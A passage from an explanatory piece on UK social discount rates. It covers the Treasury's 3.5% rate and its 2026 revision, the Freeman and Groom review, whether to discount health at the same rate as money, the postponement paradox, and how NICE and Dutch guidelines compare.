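Governments that lower their discount rates for the distant future do so mainly because they are uncertain about future growth or interest rates. They don't need to assume that citizens have decreasing impatience. The make-up of the Treasury's 3.5% rate shows how small a part impatience plays:

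discount rate = pure time preference + catastrophic risk + (μ × growth)

3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%)

The last term is the wealth effect. If consumption per person grows by 2% per year, future people will be richer, and an extra pound will add less to their well-being. μ measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises. If μ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption lowers that value by about 1%. Only the first term, half a percentage point, represents society's impatience. Even if it disappeared after year 30, the total would fall only to 3%.

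HM Treasury attributes the lower long-run rates to uncertainty about the future values of these numbers. Averaging over possible futures lowers the long-run rate, just as averaging over people with different constant rates does.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) tested this reasoning on UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Under the usual model of growth, they found little reason for the rate to fall, because changes in growth were too small and too brief. Only uncertainty about which long-run growth pattern the economy will follow produced a strong decline. On that basis, they estimated that the risk-free rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years.

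Many respondents to their survey also expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With the μ of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend, this slowdown would lower the discount rate by about 0.6 percentage points without any change in impatience.

A government can keep to its plans even if its discount rate falls with delay because of uncertainty. If growth turns out to be low, a government that uses a lower rate in year 30 is following its plan. It departs from the plan if it returns to the higher starting rate without new information that justifies it.

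### Discounting health at the same rate as money

A government that uses constant discount rates still has to decide whether to use the same rate for health and money. The case for a lower health rate is based on the wealth effect, which is that an extra pound matters less to a richer person. HM Treasury argues that an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise, so it leaves the wealth effect out of its health rate, which lowers the rate from 3.5% to 1.5%.

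Letting the money value of health rise over time gives almost the same result as discounting health at a lower rate. Suppose a healthy year is worth £30,000 today and its value grows by 2% per year. In 30 years it will be worth about £54,300, which is £19,400 today when discounted at 3.5% per year. Discounting an unchanged £30,000 at 1.5% gives £19,200.

Freeman and Groom prefer the first calculation because it lets all departments use the same discount rate. They recommend a rate of 3% for both health and money, and consider about 2% per year an acceptable default for growth in the value of health. Under these assumptions, a healthy year 30 years from now has a weight of 0.75. If the value of health grows by only 1.5% per year, their estimate of future consumption growth, the weight is 0.64. They therefore want more research on how quickly people's willingness to pay for health rises with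 income.

The health economist Hayden Holmes points out in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* that health, unlike wealth, can't be saved and has an upper limit at any moment. He thinks many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later in life. These differences are reasons to question using a single rate for both, but they don't determine what the health rate should be.

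The argument for discounting costs and health at the same rate is that a lower rate for health makes postponing any program look better, as Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out in 1983. Suppose a program costs £10,000 and produces one healthy year as soon as it starts. If the health service discounts costs at 3.5% and health at 1.5%, starting now costs £10,000 per healthy year. Starting in ten years costs £7,089 for 0.862 discounted healthy years, or about £8,200 each. Every further year of delay lowers the figure by another 1.9%, so the service would never start. With equal rates, the cost per healthy year is the same whenever the program begins.

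The paradox depends on comparing costs per healthy year while ignoring what a healthy year is worth. If a healthy year is worth £30,000 and that value rises by 2% per year, waiting no longer looks better, because the program's net benefit is £20,000 if it starts now and about £18,800 if it starts in ten years. With a starting value of £20,000, however, a ten-year delay still raises the net benefit slightly, from £10,000 to about £10,200.

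Health services seldom face this choice. Today's patients cannot wait ten years for treatment, and treating them does not stop the service from treating other patients later. The service can therefore ask whether the benefit to each group exceeds the cost. The consistency argument is stronger when a service can choose when to spend a fixed sum. If it can always buy a healthy year at the same price, money that earns 3.5% will buy 3.5% more health next year. Using a lower rate for health would then favor saving the money indefinitely.

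### Official rules in 2026

The table compares the two British approaches with the Dutch guideline and the review's proposal.

| Source | Costs | Health effects |
|---|---|---|
| NICE, standard case | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| HM Treasury, guidance of February 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75 | 1.5%, falling to 1.29% and 1.07% |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal | 3%, falling to 2.5% and 2.25% | The same rates, with a rising money value for health |
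| Dutch guideline | 3% | 1.5% |

On 28 October 2026, the Treasury replaced its February rules with a new version of *The Green Book* that changed the approach to discounting. The government lowered the headline rate to 3% from 3.5%, where it had been since 2003. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The weight given to future health also depends on whether health has a separate discount rate or a money value that rises over time.

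The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the health service in England, requires the same annual rate for costs and health effects, currently 3.5%. During a review of its methods, NICE (2022) reported evidence for changing the rate to 1.5% but kept 3.5% as the standard. Under the February rules, a healthy year 30 years in the future therefore had a weight of 0.36 in a NICE evaluation and 0.64 in a Treasury appraisal.

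NICE allows a 1.5% discount rate in exceptional cases. The treatment must greatly improve length and quality of life, restore people to full or nearly full health, and have lasting benefits. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* identified 14 evaluations between January 2007 and March 2026 that referred to this exception, of which only four met the criteria. Most of these four concerned children or extremely rare diseases. One common reason for refusal was that costs and health effects were discounted at different rates.

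The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* reports that some respondents to a consultation wanted ministers to be able to direct NICE to change its discount rate. The proposal under consultation covered only the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most NICE will normally pay for a given gain in health.

The Netherlands has used a lower rate for health than for costs since 2006, because it expects the value of health to grow. The current version of its guideline, Zorginstituut Nederland's *Guideline for economic evaluations in healthcare* (2024), lowered the rate for costs from 4% to 3% and kept 1.5% for health, according to ISPOR's *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare*. The smaller gap weakens the postponement paradox. Delaying a program by a year now reduces its cost per discounted healthy year by about 1.5%, compared with about 2.4% under the old rates.
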